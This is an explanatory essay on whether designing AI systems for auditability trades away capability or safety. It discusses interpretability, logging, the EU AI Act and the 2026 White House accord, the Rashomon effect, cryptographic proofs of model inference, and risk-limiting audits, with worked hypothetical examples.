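# Does designing AI systems for auditability trade away capability or safety?

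## What an audit needs from an AI system

An AI audit is an independent, evidence-based check of whether an AI system meets a stated standard. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it in roughly those terms and distinguish it from auditability, the properties of a system and its records that let an outsider check its behaviour against the standard. Developers can design for auditability by keeping detailed logs, making the system's outputs exactly reproducible, or choosing a model simple enough to interpret. People who build, regulate and study AI disagree about what developers give up by making these choices, and about whether the choices make anyone safer.

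In a hypothetical example, an AI system judges whether the documents for a medical device, a heating pad for back pain, meet one requirement. The manufacturer keeps a risk file, which lists fourteen hazards that remain after every design precaution, and packs an instruction booklet with each pad. The requirement is that the booklet warn the user about every hazard in the file. The system reads both documents and returns "met" or "not met". If it returns "not met" by mistake, the manufacturer spends a few days on rework. If it returns "met" by mistake, people buy a pad without being warned that it can burn them.

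### Three ways to build it

A programmer could write the system by hand, with a list of words for each hazard, such as "burn", "scald" and "overheat" for heat injury. The program searches the booklet for at least one word from each list. An auditor can read the whole program in an afternoon, predict what it will do with any booklet, and find its faults. For example, it returns "not met" for a booklet with the line "never leave the pad on bare skin for more than twenty minutes", which is a fair warning about heat but contains none of the listed words. It also passes a booklet with the line "this pad cannot burn you", because that line contains the word "burn".

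A small open-weight language model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, would handle both sentences better most of the time. Suppose the manufacturer runs it with bitwise determinism, so that the same input and configuration always give exactly the same output. The auditor can then rerun an old case from the log with the same parameters, set-up and documents, and compare the new output with the recorded one character by character. A match shows that the model produces the recorded verdict from this input and that nobody edited the verdict afterwards. The auditor can also delete one sentence from the booklet and run the case again, knowing that any change in the verdict comes from the deletion and not from chance. Rerunning the case doesn't give the reason for the verdict, though, because the calculation passes through billions of parameters and no person can follow it.

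The manufacturer could instead send the documents to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own computers. Before answering, the model works through the problem in a long text, its chain of thought. It might detect that the booklet's twenty-minute limit suits healthy adults, while the risk file mentions users with diabetes who may not feel their skin burning. Of the three builds, this one is the most likely to be right about a hard case, but the auditor has the least control over it. The wording changes from run to run, and occasionally the verdict does too. The auditor cannot load the model's parameters and has to take the company's word for which version answered. The auditor can still read the reasoning if the company discloses it, submit the same booklet fifty times and count the verdicts, and check the answer against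 the two documents.

### Four properties that come apart

These audits draw on different properties, and talk of "transparent" or "explainable" AI tends to blur them.

A system is traceable if it leaves enough records for an auditor to reconstruct which documents went in, which version of the model processed them, what came out and who acted on it. This doesn't depend on how the model works, so the frontier model can be fully traceable even though its answers vary and its workings are hidden. The rule program is easy to understand, but it isn't traceable if an employee runs it from a laptop and saves nothing. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Even good system logs can miss the causes of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) reports that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps,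 model versions and errors, and argues that many serious failures start instead with muddled roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log for the heating pad would show that a reviewer clicked "accept", but not that the reviewer assumed a colleague had read the booklet.

Determinism concerns repetition. The small model has it and remains unreadable. It has no bearing on truth either, since a deterministic system that gets the diabetes case wrong will get it wrong every time. The opposite combination is just as possible. Run the frontier model twice and it may produce two clear, well-organised arguments, one ending in "met" and the other in "not met". An auditor can follow both. (Determinism also has a looser relative, in which single outputs differ but the frequencies of different outputs hold steady. Counting verdicts over fifty runs tests for that.)

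Legibility is how easily a given checker, human or machine, can follow an output or process well enough to spot its errors. A person can keep forty keyword rules in mind but not four thousand, even if each rule is just as simple.

With forty rules, the program is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its actual calculation. For opaque systems, engineers often offer a post hoc explanation instead, which a separate method produces after the decision. Such a method might highlight the words in the booklet that seem to have influenced the small language model. The highlighting can be wrong. It may pick out "burn" when the verdict depended on the length of the warnings page, and an auditor who relies on it will then approve a system that passes any booklet with a long enough warnings page. This error cannot arise with an interpretable model, because the calculation is itself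 the explanation. A chain of thought fits neither category well, because the model writes it before the answer but may leave out whatever determined that answer.

The remaining property is the checkability of the result, meaning whether someone can establish that an answer is right without knowing how the system reached it. Suppose the small model returns "met" with a table that pairs each of the fourteen hazards with a sentence from the booklet. A reviewer can confirm that verdict in ten minutes by reading the fourteen pairs, even though the model's workings are still opaque. "Not met" is harder to confirm because it means a warning is absent, so the reviewer has to read the entire booklet. Checkability can therefore differ between two answers from the same system. The difference is helpful in this case, because the mistakes that hurt people are false "met" verdicts, which a reviewer can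 catch by reading the table.

Auditors can also check results in bulk. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's journalists did not have the program's formula, but they compared its scores with the defendants' later records and reported racial bias, a finding that the program's maker disputed. This method doesn't require access to a program's inner workings, but it needs thousands of cases and produces results only after courts have already used the scores. Cases like this explain why Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", though they consider both qualities helpful.

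### Capability, safety and the errors that get through

Capability means what a system can do, how fast, and at what cost. The three builds have no single ranking even on capability, because the rule program will process thousands of booklets before the frontier model finishes one. Safety means how much harm results from the system's use, so it depends partly on the people around the system and the mistakes they catch.

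Suppose the small model gives a wrong verdict on 10% of booklets, and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes because its tables are easy to check. The residual error, the share of cases that are wrong and that no check catches, is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. The frontier model is wrong on only 4% of booklets, but its mistakes are buried in pages of fluent argument and reviewers catch only 25% of them, which leaves 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%. If the errors are equally harmful, a manufacturer who switches to the frontier model gains accuracy but loses safety. If reviewers caught more than half of the frontier model's mistakes, the switch would reduce both the model's error rate and the residual error. Much of the argument over auditable design is about what share of mistakes real reviewers catch, which is an empirical question.

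The sum also leaves out whatever nobody thought to count. An audit's scope is the parts of the system and of the organisation around it that the auditor examines. Suppose the scope includes only the document checker. The manufacturer's engineers may discover that a short risk file passes more easily than a long one, and stop listing marginal hazards. The checker's results then improve, but customers burn themselves as often as before. This is displaced risk, meaning risk that has moved from parts inside the audit scope to parts outside it.

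### The audits now coming due

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should verify that this monitoring works as intended, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and a board committee should oversee all three.

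Dates followed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up a safety team of its own and "hire an external auditor", in the White House's words, which Reuters reported in a story that ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The same statement gives the companies until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The pledges are voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord points the auditor at the company's controls, and none of the published commitments obliges a company to build its models any differently. How much an auditor can then establish will depend on which of the four properties the models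 and their records happen to have. The methods are under strain in any case: frontier systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The European Union has gone further in its legislation. *Article 12* of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For certain biometric systems, the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties in July 2026, as the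 law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Most transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
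| Logging, technical documentation and related duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 | No |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

The transparency duties already in force do little for an auditor. The marking rule, for instance, carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, but a mark shows only that a machine produced a text, not how. The separate duty to give users of a high-risk system adequate information about it has been postponed, partly because of delays to the technical standards that auditors could check such systems against. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality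 management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2026).

The logging duty probably would not apply to the heating-pad checker even in 2028. The checker is not among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and it is unlikely to count as a safety component of the pad, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems used only for user assistance, efficiency or automation. This manufacturer, like many others, will still be able to choose whether to make its system auditable.

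### Four views of that choice

Some argue that auditable design reduces capability, because requiring systems to be readable or exactly repeatable rules out some of the best-performing ones. Others reply that developers can avoid most of that loss, because for many tasks they can find a readable model about as accurate as the opaque one if they look. More sceptical critics argue that audits improve the parts of a system that auditors examine but shift risk to the parts they do not. Some engineers and regulators maintain that auditable design makes systems safer, because people find and repair faults sooner in a system they can inspect.

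## The view that auditable design costs capability

The case for this view begins with the fact that requiring auditability leaves fewer systems to choose from. Suppose the heating-pad manufacturer could use any program to check its booklets, and one makes fewer mistakes than the rest. The manufacturer then decides that an auditor must be able to read the program in an afternoon. It can still use the best program if that program meets the condition, but otherwise it has to take a worse one. Adding the condition can never lead to a better program, because every readable program was already available.

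Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this formally. Let H be the set of models a developer is willing to consider, and H_I the interpretable ones among them. The risk of a model is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Since every member of H_I also belongs to H,

lowest risk in H ≤ lowest risk in H_I.

The same inequality holds however a developer defines "interpretable", and it also holds if the developer rules out models whose answers vary from run to run. But keeping a log doesn't restrict the choice of model, so this argument is no reason to think that traceability makes a system less accurate.

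How much capability an auditable design loses depends on the task. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the loss as one of expressivity, the range of functions that a type of model can represent. Neural networks can approximate far more functions than a short list of rules can, so no short list will fit an intricate pattern. When the pattern is simple, a restriction may sacrifice almost no capability. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) reports this for some large credit datasets, where developers required predicted default risk to move in only one direction as a given variable rose.

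### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality compares the best possible models, but a developer has too few examples to identify the best model and ends up with another one. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a model's risk into two parts. Approximation error is the risk of the best model in the set, and estimation error is the extra risk of the model the developer ends up with.

Suppose the best possible opaque checker is wrong on 4% of booklets and the best possible readable one on 6%. If the manufacturer trains each on 300 labelled booklets, the opaque checker's error rate might be five points above its minimum, because such a flexible model also fits chance patterns in the examples. The readable checker's might be only one point above. The error rates would then be 9% for the opaque checker and 7% for the readable one. With three million booklets, both should approach their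 minimums, making the opaque checker about two points more accurate. The constraint argument is therefore strongest where data are plentiful.

The argument also assumes perfect training, but relaxing that assumption doesn't always favor readable models, because a good one may exist but be infeasible to find. Dziugaite and colleagues point to a case in which finding a simple logical formula that fits the data is computationally intractable, while finding a longer one is feasible.

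The remaining assumption is that the developer is minimising the right thing. If past reviewers never considered users with diabetes, their verdicts will reflect that omission, and a more flexible model trained on those verdicts may reproduce it more faithfully. A lower measured risk would then not be evidence that the model is a better checker.

### Breiman's case for accuracy first

The inequality is consistent with losing no capability. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that in practice some is usually lost. Breiman was a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed an equation for how their data arose and drew conclusions from it. He wanted them to judge methods by how well they predicted new cases, and thought this would push them towards complexity: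 "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

The main evidence was a comparison of decision trees with random forests. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and people find it easy to follow. When Breiman showed one about trial delays to a group of Colorado judges, they saw at once which district was slow. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness, and nobody can follow the result. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets, but the margin varied widely. Its error rate was 3.4% against the single tree's 12.4% for recognising printed letters, and 24.2% against 25.3% for diagnosing diabetes.

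Breiman also denied that the readable model was more informative. In records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, which doctors are used to reading) was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. The regression's weights suggested that measurements 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives. The forest identified measurements 12 and 17 instead, so a doctor who relied on the regression would have been misled about which measurements mattered.

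The same example also counts against Breiman's rule. A regression on measurement 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, which was better than the regression on nineteen variables and within 3.4 points of the forest, a difference of about five patients. The opaque forest had helped to find this good, simple model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies more broadly that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity does not hold in general.

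The statistician David Cox raised a different difficulty in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. Breiman tested models on new cases of the same kind as the old ones, but people often want predictions for changed conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used X-rays 10% less. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. An opaque model's accuracy on past cases therefore doesn't establish that it will stay accurate when conditions change.

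### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Some medical ethicists argue that doctors were right to use these drugs, and that the same standard should apply to AI.

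Their argument depends on how well people understand what they want explained. A structural engineer can justify a bridge from first principles because mechanics is well understood. Knowledge of disease is much patchier, and plausible explanations have repeatedly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early because the people taking them developed more cancer and died more often. In a field like this, a careful trial is better evidence than a good explanation. A hospital should therefore test a diagnostic system on a defined task, compare it with current practice, use it only for that task and keep measuring its performance.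 If the system finds more disease than a readable alternative, choosing the alternative leaves some patients undiagnosed.

The usual counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A doctor who took the score as a measure of need might have sent an asthmatic home. Defenders of opaque models reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be using its predictions to judge who would die without that care. That is a fair point, but they don't explain how a hospital would notice the mismatch. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma.

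The medical precedent also doesn't count against most of auditability, only against requiring that a system's workings be understandable. A trial is itself an audit of results, and it needs good records and a fixed version of the system. Even for that requirement, the analogy is imperfect, because a drug stays the same after its trial while a company can update a model every month. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

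### Simple rules and unequal groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain conditions, simple rules reduce both fairness and accuracy. Such rules have a reputation for fairness, partly because outsiders can inspect them for bias.

A hypothetical college has 200 applicants, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's exam result and essay determine how well they will do as a student, which is scored out of ten in the table. Applicants with the same exam result and essay do equally well regardless of group, but fewer members of D have had the schooling that leads to strong results.

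| Applicant has | Value | Number from A | Number from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam pass and strong essay | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Exam pass only | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Strong essay only | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 60 |

To keep its rule simple, the college ignores the essays. It gives priority to applicants who passed the exam and chooses among them by lottery. There are 100 such applicants, with an average value of (60 × 10 + 40 × 4) ÷ 100 = 7.6, and 20 of them come from D. Suppose the college makes one exception and first admits the ten D applicants who have both a pass and a strong essay. The next table compares the expected results of these two rules and a third, under which the college reads every essay and ignores group.

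| Rule | Average value, 10 places | Share from D, 10 places | Average value, 50 places | Share from D, 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 7.6 | 20% | 7.6 | 20% |
| Exam only, with the exception | 10 | 100% | 7.9 | 29% |
| Exam and essay, ignoring group | 10 | 17% | 10 | 17% |

The exception improves both columns when there are fewer than 100 places and changes neither when there are 100 or more. The theorem generalises this. Efficiency is the average value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from D. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, each defined by some features and ignoring others, and ranks the cells by average value. At least one cell must contain people of different value. Group D is disadvantaged if the ratio of A members to D members rises with every step up in value, as it does in the first table. If D is disadvantaged and no averages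 happen to tie, then for every simple rule there is another rule that is at least as efficient and equitable for any number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that ignoring information can create an incentive to favour one group. Among applicants who passed the exam, those from A have an average value of 7.75 and those from D an average of 7. A college that reads the essays gains no efficiency from knowing an applicant's group. If it stops reading them, it can raise the average value of the applicants it admits by favouring A. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment on American laws that stopped employers from asking about criminal records. The gap in callbacks between Black and white applicants grew after the laws took effect.

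The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. The winning rule in the example uses group membership, which the law may forbid. The rule that uses every essay and ignores group is more efficient than the exam-only rule but admits a smaller share from D, so extra complexity doesn't produce equity by itself. The paper also defines "simple" narrowly, so a points table that uses every feature and gives each kind of applicant a different total doesn't count as simple, even if anyone can read it. And the model doesn't include an auditor, so it cannot show whether people would correct more mistakes under the rule they understand.

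### A claimed limit on explanations

According to the essay *The Explainability Trilemma*, adding a simple explanation to an opaque model must fail because a developer can have only two of power, simplicity and fidelity. The essay draws on a proof in *The Limits of AI Explainability* by Rao (2025), who concludes that no regulator can combine unrestricted AI capability, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error in those explanations.

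Rao treats an explanation as a function that takes the same inputs as the model and approximates its outputs. Rao measures the complexity of both by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes each one. An explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity is below some human limit. Suppose a model's shortest program is a million bits long and its explanation's is ten thousand. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than ten thousand bits. They must therefore disagree on at least one input. If capability is unrestricted, so is the model's complexity, and whatever the human limit is, some models will exceed it.

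The proof guarantees an error on only one input. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap in length grows, but the bound behind this claim is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. That means a wrong verdict on some booklet, perhaps one that nobody will ever write, if a checker returns "met" or "not met", but almost no error if a system returns a risk score to many decimal places. Rao's other results are more encouraging. For models whose output changes smoothly, an explanation that has to hold only near one case can be far shorter than one that has to hold everywhere. Explanations can also be much shorter if real inputs occupy a small part of the possible range. *The Explainability Trilemma* makes the same point about use in practice and warns that an explanation may become misleading when the inputs change, for instance with a new patient population.

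Program length is also only a rough measure of what people can follow, since a telephone directory needs a long program but is easy to read, and a few dense lines of code can confuse an expert. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may be impossible to satisfy, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. But users can interpret an output without a replica of the model. The heating-pad reviewer can confirm a "met" verdict from its table without predicting what the model would do with any other booklet. The theorem limits post hoc explanations of a model's entire behaviour, but doesn't limit the checking of individual results.

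### When lost accuracy costs lives

People who hold this view deny that they are trading safety for performance, because a weaker system makes mistakes that a stronger one would avoid, including fatal ones in medicine.

Suppose a hospital network screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have cancer. An opaque model detects 900 of the cancers and a readable one detects 850, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model leaves 50 more cancers undetected. An audit may never reveal this loss, because the readable model can work exactly as documented and still miss those cancers.

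The readable model could make up the difference if doctors used its legibility to correct its mistakes. To match the opaque model, they would have to catch 50 of the 150 cancers that the readable model missed, and more if they also caught some of the 100 that the opaque model missed. That would be hard, because a busy doctor has little reason to look again at a scan that came back clear.

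## The view that the cost can be avoided

The hospital example depends on the readable model missing more cancers than the opaque one. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many problems a readable model need not be any worse. Others would let the hospital keep the opaque model and make its results checkable. Both views imply that auditability need not reduce capability much, but they rely on different facts, so one can be right in a case where the other is wrong.

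### Many good models

Breiman thought accurate models had to be complicated, but he also noticed that on many datasets, quite different models have almost the same error rate. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. Rudin uses the effect to argue against Breiman's view.

Let F be the models a developer is willing to consider, L(f) the loss of a model f (its error rate, for example), and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. For a small margin ε, the Rashomon set contains every f in F for which

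L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

If an interpretable model g belongs to this set, then by definition choosing g over f* raises the loss by at most ε (L(g) − L(f*) ≤ ε). The claim that the set contains an interpretable model needs a separate argument.

Rudin takes the argument from earlier work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr. If each model is a point, and models that make similar predictions are close together, a large Rashomon set will probably contain whole neighbourhoods of points. A curve with many wiggles usually has a smoother curve near it that makes almost the same predictions, so a big enough neighbourhood includes both. The argument depends on the set being large and on simple models closely approximating complicated ones. If either condition fails, the set may contain no model that a person can read.

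Noise is the main reason to expect a large set. An outcome is noisy if it stays partly random even when the developer knows everything in the data, as when two borrowers with identical records behave differently. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to the next, so models that did well in training do worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, which has less room to fit chance patterns. Within that class, a larger fraction of models performs close to the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the analyst has reason to simplify even if a complicated process generated the data.

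Noise also narrows the gap between models, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the best opaque model fails to pick the likelier outcome in 4% of cases and a readable one fails in 6%. Suppose too that the unlikelier outcome happens in a fraction q of cases, independently of the models' mistakes. A model that picks wrongly with frequency e then has an error rate of

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e.

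Without noise, the two error rates are 4% and 6%. With q = 0.3, they are 31.6% and 32.4%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. If ε is one point, this smaller gap brings the readable model into the Rashomon set.

The readable and opaque models are nearly tied if the outcomes themselves are random. But if the randomness is only in the records, for instance because careless reviewers mislabelled 30% of the training booklets, the readable model still makes 50% more mistakes than the opaque one, and the bad labels hide most of the difference.

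Rudin came to this view through a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York's power grid. The team used dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the regression model, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and reformulate the problem, so Rudin credits interpretability with making the predictions more accurate overall.

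According to Rudin, Breiman missed this because his simple models were too crude. They were linear equations and trees from a 1984 program that chose each question by a rule of thumb instead of searching for the best overall tree. Computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. One commentator on Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, had already reported that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman called this result an exception, but Rudin calls it the norm, and only benchmarks can settle their disagreement.

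Even a small ε can matter. In the hospital example, the readable model missed 50 more cancers among the 100,000 people screened. That is a difference of 0.05%, so the two models would count as equally good if ε were 0.1 percentage points. The hospital would have to weight missed cancers far more heavily than false alarms for "almost as good" to mean what a patient would take it to mean.

### How far the argument reaches

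In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post hoc explanations of opaque ones. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023), Crook, Schlüter and Speith find the Rashomon argument weaker than it sounds, though they don't reject Rudin's advice.

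They object that Rudin gives no rigorous argument that Rashomon sets are typically large, or that large ones contain something simple. Their counterexamples are image recognition and language, where decades of work with hand-built features gave poor results until neural networks learned their own. Rudin's 2025 paper doesn't cite them, but in it Rudin concedes these cases, accepting that enormously complex networks dominate both fields. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to produce a large Rashomon set. That limits Rudin's claim to noisy problems with data in tables, such as credit, reoffending and many medical risks. The claim probably doesn't cover the heating-pad checker, because the text of a booklet mostly settles whether it contains a warning, and it certainly doesn't cover a general-purpose frontier model.

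Crook and colleagues also point out that a large enough decision tree is unreadable. This objection matters less because the simple models Rudin has in mind fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

Their objection about effort is harder to answer. Even when a good simple model is known to exist, it can be hard to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every dataset. Rudin can reply that current programs are fast on the datasets people have. But someone still has to learn the subject, construct better variables and try again, and those months of work might have gone into explaining the opaque model instead. Crook and colleagues therefore treat time as a third quantity. Developers of some systems must choose between performance and explainability when their time is fixed, but may improve both if they have more of it. If that is right,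 Rudin's approach avoids a loss of accuracy but requires more labour, which a hospital may be more willing to fund than a start-up.

### Proving which procedure produced a decision

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that engineers should design a system around what an overseer needs to know, so that its operator can demonstrate those facts even if parts of the system stay secret. The facts can be invariants, which are properties that hold whatever the input. The operator uses cryptography to demonstrate them.

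The hypothetical college, for example, chooses by lottery among applicants who passed the exam. A rejected applicant may suspect that the college rigged the draw, but the college doesn't want to publish everyone's exam results. It could proceed in three steps.

1. Before the draw, the college publishes cryptographic commitments to its rule, its list of applicants and a secret random number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents from outside, and the college cannot change them later.
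2. Someone outside the college then produces a second random number in public, for example by rolling dice. The draw depends on both numbers combined, so neither party can steer it alone.
3. The college runs the draw and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces anyone who checks it that the committed rule, applied to the committed list and the combined number, gives this result. It reveals nothing else about the list or the secret number.

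Without the commitments, rerunning the software would not show whether the original result was correct, because even an honest lottery gives a different result each time. Once both numbers are fixed, only one result is correct. The college could prove an invariant in the same way, for example that changing an applicant's recorded group would not change their result.

### What a proof costs for a language model

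A company that runs a language model can commit to the model's parameters and then prove that those parameters produced a given answer. The heating-pad auditor would then not have to trust the company about which version answered. Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a seven-billion-parameter model.

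Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one of them, FlashProve. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other, from the company MoonMath.ai, and compares the two. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) estimates FlashProve's proving time.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
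| Proving time | 71–93 times what a standard deployment takes to process the input | 41–50 times what Sable's own engine takes to compute the same tokens |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the parameters? | Yes | No |
| Covers by default | One token, the likeliest next one | Every token of the reply, including random choices |

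Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. An auditor could buy proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers for about $19, but a company that proved every answer would need many times the hardware it has now.

Proof can also reduce capability somewhat. Both systems generate proofs for an integer version of the model, because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on how the computer groups the operations. For the proof to describe what users receive, the company has to serve the integer version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The practical loss may still be small, since Solberg found that the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

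Song avoids the substitution by recording the ordinary model's computations as it runs and proving a random sample of them, each within a tolerance for rounding. This guarantee is looser, because at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song chose the settings to catch the cheats companies are most likely to try, such as swapping in a cheaper model, which corrupts nearly all of the computation.

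### Elections that do not depend on their software

Election officials have an easier way to check a result from software they don't trust. In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paper ballots that voters have checked make this possible, because officials can count them without the machine.

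A risk-limiting audit can confirm a result from a random sample of those ballots. Suppose a machine reports that candidate A beat candidate B by 60% to 40%. Officials draw ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.2 for each ballot for A and by 0.8 for each ballot for B, and they confirm the result if the score reaches 20. If the candidates had actually tied, each ballot would on average leave the score unchanged, since 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If A had lost, the chance would be lower. If officials stop before the score reaches 20, they count every ballot by hand, so a wrong outcome survives the audit at most 5% of the time. When the machine is right, they need about 150 ballots on average, however many people voted. If the reported result is 51% to 49%, they need about 15,000.

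The heating-pad checker suits this kind of audit because an expert can compare the risk file with the booklet without using the model. An expert who rechecks 299 randomly chosen "met" verdicts and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such verdicts are wrong, whichever model produced them. But this only limits the overall error rate, and the verdict on any particular pad might still be wrong. Many AI decisions also have no equivalent of a paper ballot to check them against; a bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

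### When a regulator should permit an opaque model

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, consider a regulator who cannot follow a lender's credit-scoring model in full. The regulator can insist on a simple model and control it completely. Alternatively, the regulator can permit any model and set limits on a short summary of it, a linear equation that approximates the score from a few variables. Let f be the score that the lender would choose and f_P the score that the regulator would prefer. Under the paper's assumptions, the regulator should permit the complex model if

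smallest squared error in describing f − f_P < smallest squared error in describing f_P,

where both descriptions must be simple equations. In other words, complexity is acceptable when the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal score.

For example, having a home-equity credit line might be a good sign in ordinary years and a bad one in a recession. A lender who cares about the average year will reward it, and a regulator who worries about recessions will want to penalise it. They disagree about this one variable, so the regulator should audit it, however complicated the rest of the credit score is. A summary based on past defaults might explain more of the score and still miss the problem.

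Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 American credit files, and the complex model could use more than 500 variables. They measured how much more often a lender would approve non-minority applicants than minority ones.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no oversight | 4.5 points |
| Simple model only | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, with limits on a summary of its overall behaviour | 0.9 points |
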